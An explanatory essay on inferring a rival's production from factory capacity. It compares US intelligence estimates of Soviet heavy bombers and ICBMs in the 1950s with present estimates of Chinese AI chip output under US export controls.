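# Estimating a rival's output from its factories, from Soviet bombers to Chinese AI chips

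## What does it mean to infer output from capacity?

Inferring output from capacity means estimating how many weapons or machines a rival makes from what an observer knows about the factories that could make them. Analysts use this method when a rival can hide its finished goods more easily than its factories. A factory is large and stays in one place, while bombers can sit on remote airfields and computer chips in closed data centres. US intelligence agencies used the method for Soviet heavy bombers and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the 1950s and early 1960s, and analysts now use it for Chinese AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models.

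A factory's size limits how much it can produce, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating how much it actually produces within that limit.

### From capacity to output

Capacity is the most a plant could make in a period with its present buildings, machines and workers. Output is the number of finished, usable units it makes in that period. The US Federal Reserve's regular series *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* treats capacity as "sustainable maximum output", meaning the most a plant can keep making on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs to run its equipment.

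The word "sustainable" in that definition means that capacity is not a hard ceiling, and the Federal Reserve expressly sets it below the rate a plant might reach for a short time. The Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong ran at nearly 103 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). The definition also assumes that inputs are available, so any estimate of output based on capacity has to account for shortages.

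Three fractions stand between the two quantities. Utilisation is the share of capacity in use. Allocation is the share of the plant's work that goes to the product under study, since an aircraft factory may build several types and a chip factory may serve many customers. Yield is the share of what the plant processes that works at the end. It matters little for aircraft, because a builder can repair a faulty airframe, and a great deal for chips, because a tiny flaw can ruin one. So:

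**Output = capacity × utilisation × allocation × yield**

This holds only while the other necessary inputs are plentiful. A bomber needs engines, and most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory mounted beside the processor. The scarcest necessary input is the binding constraint, which caps output however plentiful the others are. If S is the supply of that input in the period and each unit needs n of it, output is the smaller of the product above and S ÷ n.

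A shortage of one component can limit output more than factory capacity does. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could produce as many as 1.5 million dies (rectangles of circuitry cut from a silicon disc) in 2025. It expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Even if each chip used two dies, more than half of the dies would have had no memory to go with them.

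### How the errors multiply

In an invented example, an analyst believes that a factory can make 10,000 units a month, that it runs at 80 per cent of capacity, that half its work goes to the product in question and that 60 per cent of the units pass inspection. Each of the four figures could be wrong by a quarter either way.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (units a month) | 7,500 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
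| Utilisation | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Allocation | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Yield | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| **Output (units a month)** | **759** | **2,400** | **5,859** |

The highest estimate is 7.7 times the lowest, although no single figure behind them looked very doubtful. The high estimate is about 3,460 units above the central one, while the low estimate is only about 1,640 below it, so an analyst who leans high on every factor can be further off than one who leans low on every factor.

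If the four errors are independent, the extremes are unlikely, because some errors will cancel others. If every value within each range is also equally probable, output falls between roughly 1,400 and 3,700 about nine times in ten. But independence is a strong assumption. An analyst who has decided that the rival is running a crash programme will raise the estimates of utilisation and allocation together, and the errors will then add up instead of cancelling.

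Now suppose that each unit needs one engine and that the rival gets only 1,500 engines a month. Output cannot exceed 1,500, so an analyst who knows about the engines can rule out the upper part of the range and give a much tighter estimate. Without that information, the analyst will keep reporting 2,400, which is at least 60 per cent too high, and more research on the factory will not correct the error.

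Forecasts add another step:

**Future stock = present stock + rate of output × time**

If the rival already has 5,000 units, it will have 62,600 after two years at the central rate, about 23,000 at the low rate and about 146,000 at the high rate. By then the opening stock hardly matters, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rate. The stock and the rate are often not independent, because analysts may estimate the rate by dividing the units they have seen by the months since production began. If they count the same units twice, they double both the stock and the rate. An error of this kind at a Moscow air show in 1955 contributed to a forecast of hundreds of heavy bombers.

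Forecasters also allow for a learning curve, the fall in labour or time per unit as a plant builds more units. On an "80 per cent curve", a common assumption for aircraft, each doubling of the total built cuts the labour per unit by a fifth. After three doublings a unit takes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the original labour, so the same workforce can build nearly twice as many a month. The assumption suits series production, the regular manufacture of a settled design. Learning raises output only where labour is the limit, and not where parts such as engines or memory are short.

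### Could make, likely to make, has made

People who quote these estimates easily confuse three claims. To say what a rival *could* make, an analyst needs to know the plant and its inputs. To say what the rival is *likely* to make, the analyst must also judge what its leaders want and what else they might do with the same resources. Evidence of what the rival *has made* comes from the goods themselves, through sightings, serial numbers, deliveries or sales.

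US intelligence officers distinguished between the forces the Soviet Union could build and those it would build. In March 1956 they completed NIE 11-56, an estimate of Soviet ability to attack the United States through mid-1959, which the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reprints. In its foreword they described forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire" and was "likely to acquire" by 1959, but added that they could not say with confidence that it would have them. To judge what was likely, they reasoned about Soviet leaders' plans, which they could not have learned by observing factories. They expected those leaders to think it mandatory to strengthen their means of attacking American nuclear forces, to have to rely mainly on aircraft while missiles matured, and therefore to put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The foreword also allowed that Moscow might change its bomber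 goals or concentrate on missiles instead. By the late 1950s, according to the CIA history, it had chosen missiles.

The vocabulary did not help busy readers distinguish the claims. NIE 11-56 was about Soviet "gross capabilities", which a footnote defined as the probable maximum scale of attack, before any combat losses, by existing forces or by forces likely to exist at a future date. For a future date, the term therefore described the maximum attack by forces that were themselves only likely to exist.

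The same ambiguity affects decisions about chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to China. US officials had concluded that Huawei would be capable of producing a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Bloomberg also noted talk that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000. Both could be true, since the first figure is an estimate of capacity and the second a plan. A government that bases policy on the larger figure is treating the most Huawei could make as a forecast of what it will make.

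### The Soviet case: who estimated, and what they could see

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) was the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question of national policy. General Walter Bedell Smith introduced these estimates in 1950, soon after he became Director of Central Intelligence, the official who headed the CIA and coordinated the other agencies. He gave the work to a small Office of National Estimates inside the CIA, where a board of senior officers, including historians, generals and admirals, oversaw some 25 to 30 professional staff.

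The office first sent out terms of reference, a list of the questions the estimate had to answer. The State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services replied with written contributions, each mainly on its own field. The office then wrote a draft, and representatives of the agencies argued over the wording before the heads of the agencies met as a committee to approve it. The estimate was formally the Director's own, so the other chiefs could not outvote him. But he could not make them agree, so an agency that disagreed put its dissent in a footnote. The same process could produce a Special NIE (SNIE) when a particular question arose.

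The main estimates of Soviet forces came out every year and had to be ready by November or December to fit the American budget cycle. The agencies therefore had to produce new figures by then, even when they had little new evidence.

The United States often had very little direct information about Soviet weapons. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992) describes how, by 1949, the Soviet Union had concealed its bombers, missiles, submarines and nuclear plants from outside view. The United States held many captured German photographs and documents, but these were going out of date. Its main current source on military installations was prisoners of war, whom it questioned when they returned from Soviet captivity. It also learned about Soviet research from German scientists whom the Soviet Union had taken east after the war and was now releasing.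 All this information was fragmentary, and the supply of returning Germans would soon run out.

American aircraft also flew along the Soviet borders and sometimes crossed them briefly where radar cover was thin. One reached Igarka in Siberia, 450 miles inland. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that from 1950 Soviet fighters attacked any aircraft that came near, beginning with a US Navy patrol plane over the Baltic that April. Most of the industrial interior stayed out of reach. The Soviet government limited what it showed to events it controlled, such as the May Day parade. According to the CIA history, these events often obscured as much as they revealed.

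The U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet, provided better evidence. The State Department's *U-2 Incident* dates the plane's first flight over Moscow and Leningrad to 4 July 1956, four months after the agencies completed NIE 11-56. President Eisenhower allowed few flights because he disliked the risk, and he ended them after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

### The Chinese case: SMIC, Huawei and the export controls

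Most companies that design advanced chips have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Foundries build many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and usually state their capacity as the number of wafers they can start each month. The world's leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips. China's largest is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, or SMIC.

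Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms equipment company, designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC manufactures chips to its designs. But a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers, according to the research group Epoch AI. The total number of Ascend chips therefore includes some whose processor dies SMIC did not make.

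SMIC is a listed company that publishes accounts, so outsiders have far more to start from than they did with any Soviet aircraft plant. *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits* reported that in the third quarter of 2025 SMIC had capacity for 1.02 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month and used 95.8 per cent of it. SMIC's *Interim Report* (2026) counts one 12-inch wafer as 2.25 8-inch wafers, so that capacity equals about 450,000 12-inch wafers a month. But this figure covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, and most of its business is in older and simpler ones. AI chips need the "7 nm-class" process, which SMIC uses for its advanced chips, and its capacity for that process is scarce.

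Huawei also has to share SMIC's 7nm capacity with other chipmakers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described the competition for it in July 2026. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reported that SMIC's co-chief executive said in November that the company had adjusted its overall allocation of capacity because demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than the rest. An outsider can look up utilisation for the whole company and still not know how many advanced wafers carry Huawei's designs.

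The count matters because of US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. It also bars Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign foundries, and it works with its allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this forces China to make its AI chips at home, with tools that lag the best. What Chinese factories can make therefore directly affects how much the controls achieve. If Huawei can supply most of what Chinese companies need, a ban on Nvidia's chips reduces Nvidia's sales and holds China back very little. If Huawei cannot, every shipment the United States licenses adds a good deal to China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis argues that Huawei cannot, and calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing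 power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Export rules have changed while people argue over the count. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for selling chips up to about the H200's level. Officials now judge applications case by case, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. In November, the Commerce Department issued a temporary rule restricting access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

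Some estimates come from companies with money at stake. Nvidia, which stands to gain from looser controls, gave the US government a report that put Huawei's sales at 1 million AI chips in 2025. The Wire China noted that this was far above the Commerce Secretary's figure.

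## How did an air show and a Moscow factory become a forecast of 800 heavy bombers?

In January 1957 the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have about 800 heavy bombers in service by mid-1960. By then, Soviet factories had built about 200. The mistake began at an air show in 1955, where American observers counted some aircraft more than once, but that explains only a small part of it. By late 1956 the agencies had a nearly correct count of existing bombers, but they still raised the forecast because it depended mostly on what they thought Soviet leaders needed.

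The argument was about four Soviet bombers. The M-4, which Western officers called the Bison, was a heavy bomber with four jet engines, comparable to the American B-52. The Tu-95, or Bear, was a heavy bomber with four turboprops. The Tu-16, or Badger, was a medium jet bomber that could reach the United States only on a one-way mission. All three were replacing the Tu-4, or Bull, a piston-engined copy of the American B-29.

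### What observers saw in Moscow

The Bison first appeared in public at the May Day parade of 1954. American analysts had been expecting something like it. According to the CIA's historian, they assumed that Soviet designers would go from the Bull to an equivalent of the B-36, the giant American bomber of the early 1950s, and then to a jet like the B-52, with mass production by the end of the decade. In NIE 11-5-54 the agencies projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959.

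A display in 1955 upset this timetable. Ten Bisons flew repeatedly past the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers took them for at least 20. Analysts then made the usual allowance for aircraft under repair and concluded that the Soviet Union might have as many as 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence, so the estimate was up to four times too high. The repeated passes doubled the count, and the repair allowance doubled it again. The allowance would normally have been sensible, but the Soviet air force had apparently made a special effort to get every Bison into the air.

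Accounts of the show differ. The CIA's historian calls it Aviation Day in one passage and May Day in another, while the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) places it in July and includes Bears among the ten aircraft. The repeated passes more likely took place in July, because Aviation Day was the summer show at Tushino airfield in Moscow. Observers may also have seen a number of Bisons that spring, which would explain the confusion.

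The double count also inflated the apparent production rate. Forty Bisons in the 14 months between May 1954 and July 1955 would mean nearly three a month, while ten would mean fewer than one. An analyst who started from three a month and allowed for a learning curve would soon forecast hundreds. Three Bears flew at Tushino that July, and they too seemed to be in series production. The analysts concluded that the Soviets had begun a build-up, possibly a large one.

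Better evidence arrived within a year. On 26 April 1956, competent observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), a National Intelligence Estimate on whether Moscow could be misleading American intelligence. Because all 34 aircraft were in the air at once, nobody could have counted the same one twice, so the agencies had a firm minimum. They then cut their estimate of how many bombers Soviet factories had built by 1 July 1956 to about 40 of each type. The CIA's later production tables suggest the true number was about 35 of each.

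### From a requirement to a forecast

NIE 11-56, of March 1956, estimated that Soviet units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, though it described the evidence for Bears in any unit as tenuous. It forecast that by mid-1959 Soviet factories would have produced about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears, and that 400 Bisons and 300 Bears would be in operational units. To reach those production totals, the factories would have had to complete about 16 Bisons and 10 Bears a month for three and a half years, but in 1956 they completed about two Bisons and three Bears a month.

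The estimators did not claim to know Soviet plans. They wrote of the future bomber force's size, "We lack sufficient intelligence to estimate with a confidence that satisfies us." So they began with the existing air units. They had no evidence that Moscow meant to disband any of them, and they assumed it would bring them closer to full strength and replace all 760 of the old Bulls with newer types. They therefore projected that the force would grow from 1,145 bombers in January 1956 to 1,400 in mid-1959, when half would be heavy bombers.

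The forecast number of bombers thus depended heavily on the number of places to fill. The estimators also considered production capability, but mainly to test whether Soviet industry could supply that many aircraft. In the foreword they explained that, because the evidence was so fragmentary, they had worked partly "on the basis of judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements".

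In the deception estimate, approved in May 1957, the agencies restated that foreword's basic argument that the Soviet Union needed an intercontinental force, would have to rely mainly on bombers for some years, and would therefore build heavy bombers. Both premises were reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow, because Soviet leaders could also accept a weak intercontinental force for a few years while they waited for missiles, which is roughly what they did.

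The estimators acknowledged that their forecast "must be based more on deduction and argument, and less on tangible evidence" than an estimate of the current situation. They added that a mistake in the count of existing bombers would only slightly affect the figure for 1960. They meant this as reassurance that Moscow would find it hard to manipulate the forecast with false evidence, but it also meant that accurate evidence could not easily correct it.

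### The forecast reaches 800

The highest forecast came in SNIE 11-6-57, published as the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957). The agencies estimated that Soviet units had 40 Bisons and 35 Bears on 1 October 1956, the same numbers they had given for 1 January that year. Yet they now expected 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960.

They gave four pieces of evidence:

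- The number of long-range bomber regiments had risen from 48 to 61 between January and October 1956.
- Newer aircraft had been replacing Bulls since 1954.
- Moscow had developed the Bison and the Bear and put them into units, which suggested that it wanted a heavy bomber force.
- Soviet engineers seemed to be working on refuelling in flight.

All of this would have been equally true of a country that meant to build 150 heavy bombers, because none of it was a production rate. The estimators reached 800 by considering what the Soviet Union would require in a general war. They judged that Soviet industry could build that many, but noted that the country would have to give a larger share of its aircraft plants to heavy bombers. In terms of the previous section's formula, the capacity existed, but allocation had to rise, and nobody had yet seen it do so.

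The Army's intelligence chief objected to this step. In a long footnote, he calculated that the Soviet Union would have to add more than ten Bisons a month to reach 500, while the evidence showed it making two or three, a rate that had hardly changed for some time. Reaching that number would also require factories then building other aircraft to switch to Bisons in the near future, and every plant to run at or near its best possible rate. He proposed stating the forecast as a range of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears, with the lower end assuming that production would continue as it was.

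The Army's method was better than the majority's, but its lower figures were still far too high. Like the majority, the Army assumed that a working production line would keep running. Its minimum of 240 Bears depended on the Bear line delivering four or five aircraft a month until 1960, but by the CIA's later count, Soviet factories made no Bears after 1956.

Tankers were another difficulty. Without refuelling, the Bison could reach only part of the United States and return, and the estimators calculated that a force of 500 would need some 350 tankers that could match its speed and altitude. These would have to be large aircraft, probably Bisons or Bears themselves, and would compete with the bombers for the same plants. The majority concluded that Moscow would build the bombers first and fall short on tankers. The Army thought instead that the need for tankers made a force of 500 Bisons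 less likely. Neither side considered, at least in these passages, that Soviet leaders might buy few Bisons because of their short range. The CIA's historian later concluded that those leaders never thought the Bison a satisfactory aircraft.

The agencies also gave less prominence to their main caveat. The State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff wanted the foreword to repeat NIE 11-56's warning about how little confidence the forecast deserved, and to add that Moscow might put less effort into heavy bombers. The warning appeared only in their footnote. A reader who went straight to the conclusions would read that the Soviet Union "will probably have" the larger force.

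### What the agencies knew about the factory

Only one plant ever made the Bison, according to a comparison of American and Soviet bombers by the CIA (1965). This was Airframe Plant No. 23 at Fili, in a bend of the Moscow River less than four nautical miles west of the Kremlin. The CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957) came out that October, nine months after the forecast of 800, so it was not the source of that forecast. But it shows how much the United States knew about the most important Soviet heavy bomber factory while the argument was still going on.

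The CIA's analysts measured the factory's roofs in aerial photographs that German aircraft had taken in September 1942, and arrived at about 2.1 million square feet. The photographs did not show how many storeys lay under each roof, so the analysts used interrogations of returned German prisoners of war to add about 280,000 square feet for upper floors. This brought their estimate of the factory's floor space at the end of the war to about 2.4 million square feet.

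For the years since then, the analysts had ground photographs from observers they considered reliable. These showed three large new buildings at the western end of the site, completed by early 1956, which the analysts estimated at 420,000 square feet. This brought the plant's total floor space to 2.8 million square feet, making it one of the five largest airframe factories in the country. Final assembly took place in one hall of about 480 by 400 feet, or 7 per cent of that space.

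Analysts normally estimate capacity by multiplying a plant's floor area by the output per square foot of a similar plant at home. To do this, they need to know what work is done in that space. The CIA's analysts did not know the layout of the final assembly hall, so they could not work out how aircraft moved through it. They also did not know what the new buildings were for. They tentatively linked two of them to the Bison because reports of the construction and of the first Bison production had arrived at about the same time. They guessed that workers made subassemblies in those two, and wings or fuselages in the third new building. The German prisoners could not help with these questions because the plant had changed a good deal after they left.

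Even with perfect knowledge of the buildings, the analysts could have inferred little about output. Plant 23's floor area stayed roughly the same after early 1956, when the last new buildings were complete, but its annual output more than halved and then nearly doubled. By the CIA's later count, the plant delivered 25 Bisons in 1956, 33 in 1957, 14 in 1958 and 26 in 1959.

The CIA had to observe the aircraft themselves to learn the production rate. In May 1957 the Office of National Estimates said its figures for operational units were based on observed deliveries. A year later the CIA devoted a 28-page study to the subject, *Production of Bison Aircraft at Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1958). By 1960 its analysts could give quarterly figures: four Bisons in the first quarter, nine in the second, three in the third, and five or six in the fourth, when poor visibility hampered their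 observations of the plant.

### What the U-2 settled

The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* describes eight U-2 flights beyond the Iron Curtain between 20 June and 10 July 1956, five of them over the Soviet Union. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and interpreters found no Bisons at any of them, although the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography, and the White House relied on them when it refused Air Force requests for extra B-52s.

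According to the same account, the interpreters could write "finis" to the controversy by the end of August. They had certainly refuted the claim about existing bombers. But the estimators knew of about 25 home bases for long-range bombers, so the July flights had covered little more than a third of them. An empty airfield does not show how many aircraft are at the others. More importantly, no photograph taken in 1956 could show what Soviet factories would build by 1960. The agencies approved the forecast of 800 bombers more than four months after the interpreters finished.

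The doubts began before the photographs. According to the German library catalogue AGGB, Sherman Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates, sent the Director a memorandum headed "Soviet Heavy Bomber Problem" on 2 July 1956. A U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union two days later.

Secrecy limited the use of the U-2 pictures. The CIA let only people in particular posts see them and considered the information too sensitive for its own publications, so many analysts who could have used it never saw it. In November 1956 the CIA began to give out lower figures for Bison production without naming the source. Some members of Congress, who had never heard of the U-2, suggested that either someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force or the White House had ordered lower ones to save money.

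The lower figures did affect American production. When reports of fast Soviet production were circulating, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson called for raising the planned rate of B-52 production from 17 a month to 20. A year later, as Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reported, he said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet output, and he cut the planned rate to 15.

### How the forecast came down

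The estimators began lowering their figures in the spring of 1957. A memorandum of 11 March was titled *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* (1957). The previous August, the agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in operational units by mid-1957. On 16 May, in the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the board of the Office of National Estimates put the numbers at probably 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The board wrote that the Soviet programme had "again lagged behind our estimates", and this called the forecast of 800 into question.

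They also noticed a clue to the reason. Soviet factories were still building Badgers, which were medium bombers, at a high rate. This evidence about how the Soviets were allocating production raised the possibility that the future force would contain many more medium bombers than the agencies had assumed, and perhaps far fewer heavy ones.

Yet the board advised against an immediate correction. It had inconclusive signs that Plant 23 was at last speeding up, as it in fact was, and 1957 became the Bison's best year. The board also expected better evidence within months and did not want to publish new bomber figures separately from the forecasts for submarines and missiles. It proposed asking the armed services for their contributions a month early and settling the question in the regular annual estimate. The forecast of 800 therefore stood for another half-year, although the people responsible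 for it no longer trusted it.

The annual estimate was NIE 11-4-57, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), which the agencies approved on 12 November. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the president's staff secretary, later compared its bomber figures with those of its successor. The new forecast for 1960 was 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers together, but the agencies disagreed about this range. The Air Force thought the figures should cover only bombers, which would have made the total force larger. The Navy accepted only the lower end, and the Army and the Joint Staff thought the whole range was too high.

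In NIE 11-4-58 the agencies cut the figure for 1960 to between 100 and 200, at least two-thirds lower than a year earlier. They did so because they now believed that Moscow had probably decided, within the last year or so, against a rapid build-up with its current heavy bombers.

| Estimate | Heavy bombers thought to be in units at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | – | about 100 jets by mid-1959 |
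| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 75 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| SNIE 11-6-57 (January 1957) | 75 | 800 by mid-1960 |
| NIE 11-4-57 (November 1957) | 90–150 | 400–600 in 1960 |
| NIE 11-4-58 (1958) | 100–125 | 100–200 in 1960 |

*The last two rows include tankers, though the Air Force disputed this for NIE 11-4-57.*

The oldest forecast in the table, from 1954, was one of the best. By the CIA's later count, Soviet workers had built between 105 and 110 Bisons by mid-1959, almost exactly the number of jet heavy bombers that the agencies had projected. Luck must have played a part, since the estimators knew very little. But they had correctly assumed an unhurried programme, and their successors abandoned that assumption because of evidence that arrived over the next two years.

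### Where the capacity went

The estimators had been right that Soviet industry could build many bombers. The CIA's *The Aircraft Industry of the Sino-Soviet Bloc 1960* (1961) gives the agency's count, as of January 1961, of the aircraft each plant had made. Between 1955 and 1960 the Soviet Union produced 141 Bisons and 52 Bears. In roughly the same years three other plants, at Kuybyshev, Kazan and Voronezh, produced about 1,830 Badgers.

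By the CIA's figures, a Bison's airframe weighed about 104,000 pounds and a Badger's about 47,000, so the Badgers that Soviet workers completed from 1955 to 1958 had the same total airframe weight as some 760 Bisons. Weight is only a rough guide, because a heavy bomber also needs larger halls, different tools and more engines. Still, the comparison suggests that an increase on the scale of the forecasts was not physically absurd. The Soviet Union preferred to build Badgers, though, and would have had to give up most of them to build that many more heavy bombers.

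The Soviet Union briefly matched the United States in heavy bomber production. In 1955 Soviet plants completed 38, while the American armed forces accepted 34. In 1957 the Americans accepted 173, and Soviet production fell to 33. Over the six years, the United States accepted 630 and the Soviet Union built 193.

When Badger production ended, most of the capacity did not go to another bomber. The plants at Kazan and Voronezh turned to jet and turboprop airliners and transports, although Kazan later took on a new supersonic medium bomber as well. The Bear's plant, also at Kuybyshev, overhauled existing Bears and built the Tu-114, a huge turboprop transport. Between 1955 and 1959, bombers' share of Soviet spending on aircraft fell from 64 per cent to 18 per cent, while the share for transports rose from 3 per cent to 58 per cent.

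But transports took up only about a third of the capacity that bombers had freed. Between 1955 and 1959, annual bomber production fell by some 31 million pounds of airframe, while transport production rose by about 11 million. Some plants switched partly or wholly to missiles. The CIA's analysts had no information that the industry's total capacity had shrunk, so a good deal of it was probably idle or lightly used. Both utilisation and the share of work that went to heavy bombers had fallen.

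Plant 23 kept building about two Bisons a month. The CIA's *Soviet Aircraft Production*, a June 1959 briefing for the National Security Council, suggested that Moscow might be keeping the line open to preserve its production capability and skilled workers. If so, the line's output was a poor sign of the force Moscow intended to have, because Moscow was building a few bombers so that it could build more later if it chose to.

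### How many Bisons there were

The final count is uncertain. In the 1961 study, the CIA's analysts estimated that 143 Bisons had been built, including two before 1955, and thought the true number lay between 134 and 149. Decades later, the CIA's historian put the total at fewer than 100.

The historian's figure is hard to reconcile with what the agencies found soon afterwards. The CIA's *Revision of Estimated Soviet Strength in Heavy Bombers* (August 1962) put the number of Bisons in operational units, including tankers, at 100 to 120. Factories must have built at least that many, plus some for testing or to replace losses. The CIA's *Follow-up to Briefing of Senator Stennis and Bomber Defense Sub-Committee* (1969) is less helpful, because the 75 to 85 Bisons that analysts expected to remain in mid-1970 would fit either total.

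The count of 143 is therefore the more credible of the two, though it may be somewhat high. It came from years of observing the only plant that made the aircraft, and it included a margin of error. The count of Bears was less reliable, and the agencies had to raise it in 1962. Even with that correction, the Soviet Union had built little more than a quarter of the forecast 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

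## Why did estimates of Soviet missiles rest on what factories could build?

American observers had seen the Soviet bombers whose future numbers they overestimated, but until 1961 they could not identify with certainty any Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) site outside the test range, or the factory that made the missiles. The intelligence agencies therefore assumed that a factory existed, assigned it a production rate and calculated how many missiles it would have delivered by a given date. In February 1960 they concluded that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but it deployed its first type of ICBM on only four operational launch pads.

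The "missile gap" was the Soviet lead in missiles that Americans feared. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, say it compared the ICBMs the United States then planned with estimates of future Soviet ones. The Americans knew their own programme but largely had to deduce the Soviet figure.

### Flights without a factory

The Soviet Union began firing long-range missiles in August 1957 from a new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan towards the Kamchatka Peninsula, about 3,500 nautical miles away. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, from the same range. US intelligence could track these flights, and by 1 April 1960 it had counted 30 attempts to launch an intercontinental ballistic missile, 25 of them successful, according to the Guided Missile and Astronautics Intelligence Committee's *Evaluation of Evidence on Soviet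 ICBM Production* (1960).

Analysts could judge from the flights whether the missile worked and how far it could travel, but not how many more the Soviet Union had. The 1960 version of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* reported that an "exhaustive re-examination" had failed to establish a production rate or to identify any missile unit or any launch site beyond the test range. The agencies still believed that series production had begun, because almost three years of mostly successful tests had passed and the firings had become more frequent since early 1959. They thought this made the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's announcement of series production that January more believable.

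The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (NIE 11-8-61, 1961) explained that intelligence agencies could base bomber estimates on good information about production and air units, but had no such firm basis for missile estimates.

Soviet secrecy made the lack of evidence hard to interpret. According to the same estimate, Soviet officials moved missile equipment at night, rerouted foreigners who might see it and gave missile troops special addresses that hid where they were stationed. If analysts found no launch sites, the Soviet Union might have hidden them well or might have built very few. Until September 1961, the agencies disagreed about which was true.

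### Ten, 100 and 500 missiles

Two months after Sputnik, the agencies completed SNIE 11-10-57, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They defined a "first operational capability" as 10 missiles in the hands of trained units at completed launch sites and a "substantial" capability as 500, and said both numbers were arbitrary. They expected the first 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They judged that the Soviet Union could probably have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10.

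The analysts admitted that they did not know which factories were working on the missile and had no direct evidence of preparations to mass-produce it. To see whether 500 missiles was feasible, they imagined a programme whose output rose from six or seven a month to a peak of about 40 within 10 to 14 months. Testing, training and reserves would use some of the missiles, so the factories might have to make more than 700 to put 500 at launch sites. If output rose steadily for a year, the factories would make about 280 that year and the other 420 in the next ten or eleven months. That would take a little under two years in total, which is close to the shorter of the two periods in the estimate.

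But the agencies chose the rate of 40 a month because it was compatible with an arbitrary force of 500, not because they had derived it from any factory. The calculation could therefore show that Soviet industry was able to build such a force in that time, but not that it was doing so.

The estimators also worked out the cost of 50 bases, each with ten missiles and five launchers. They priced four versions, from missile trains to underground launchers built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. The total came to between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, without warheads. The ten missiles for each base accounted for $7 million, between a tenth and a sixth of the base's total cost. The agencies could therefore see as early as 1957 that making the missiles would be the smaller part of the work. They still judged that any of the four versions was well within Soviet means.

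NIE 11-5-58, the 1958 version of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, moved the estimated date of the first ten missiles to some time in 1959. It judged that the Soviet Union was technically and industrially capable of having 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. A footnote warned that these figures were arbitrary measures of Soviet capacity and did not represent probable requirements or stockpiles. But the same paragraph stated that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable force as early as practicable. A reader who combined that intention with the capacity figures, and missed the footnote, would take 500 missiles in 1961 as a forecast.

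### One factory or two

In NIE 11-8-59, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), the agencies tried to estimate the force that the Soviet Union would probably have. They wrote in the foreword that the estimate's "critical feature" was their judgment of Soviet force goals.

To judge those goals, they calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would want. For each kind of American target, they worked out how many missiles the planner would need on launchers to be 90 per cent sure of doing severe damage, given the missile's accuracy, reliability and warhead. They multiplied this by the number of such targets and added up the results. They then allowed for missiles under repair or used in tests and training.

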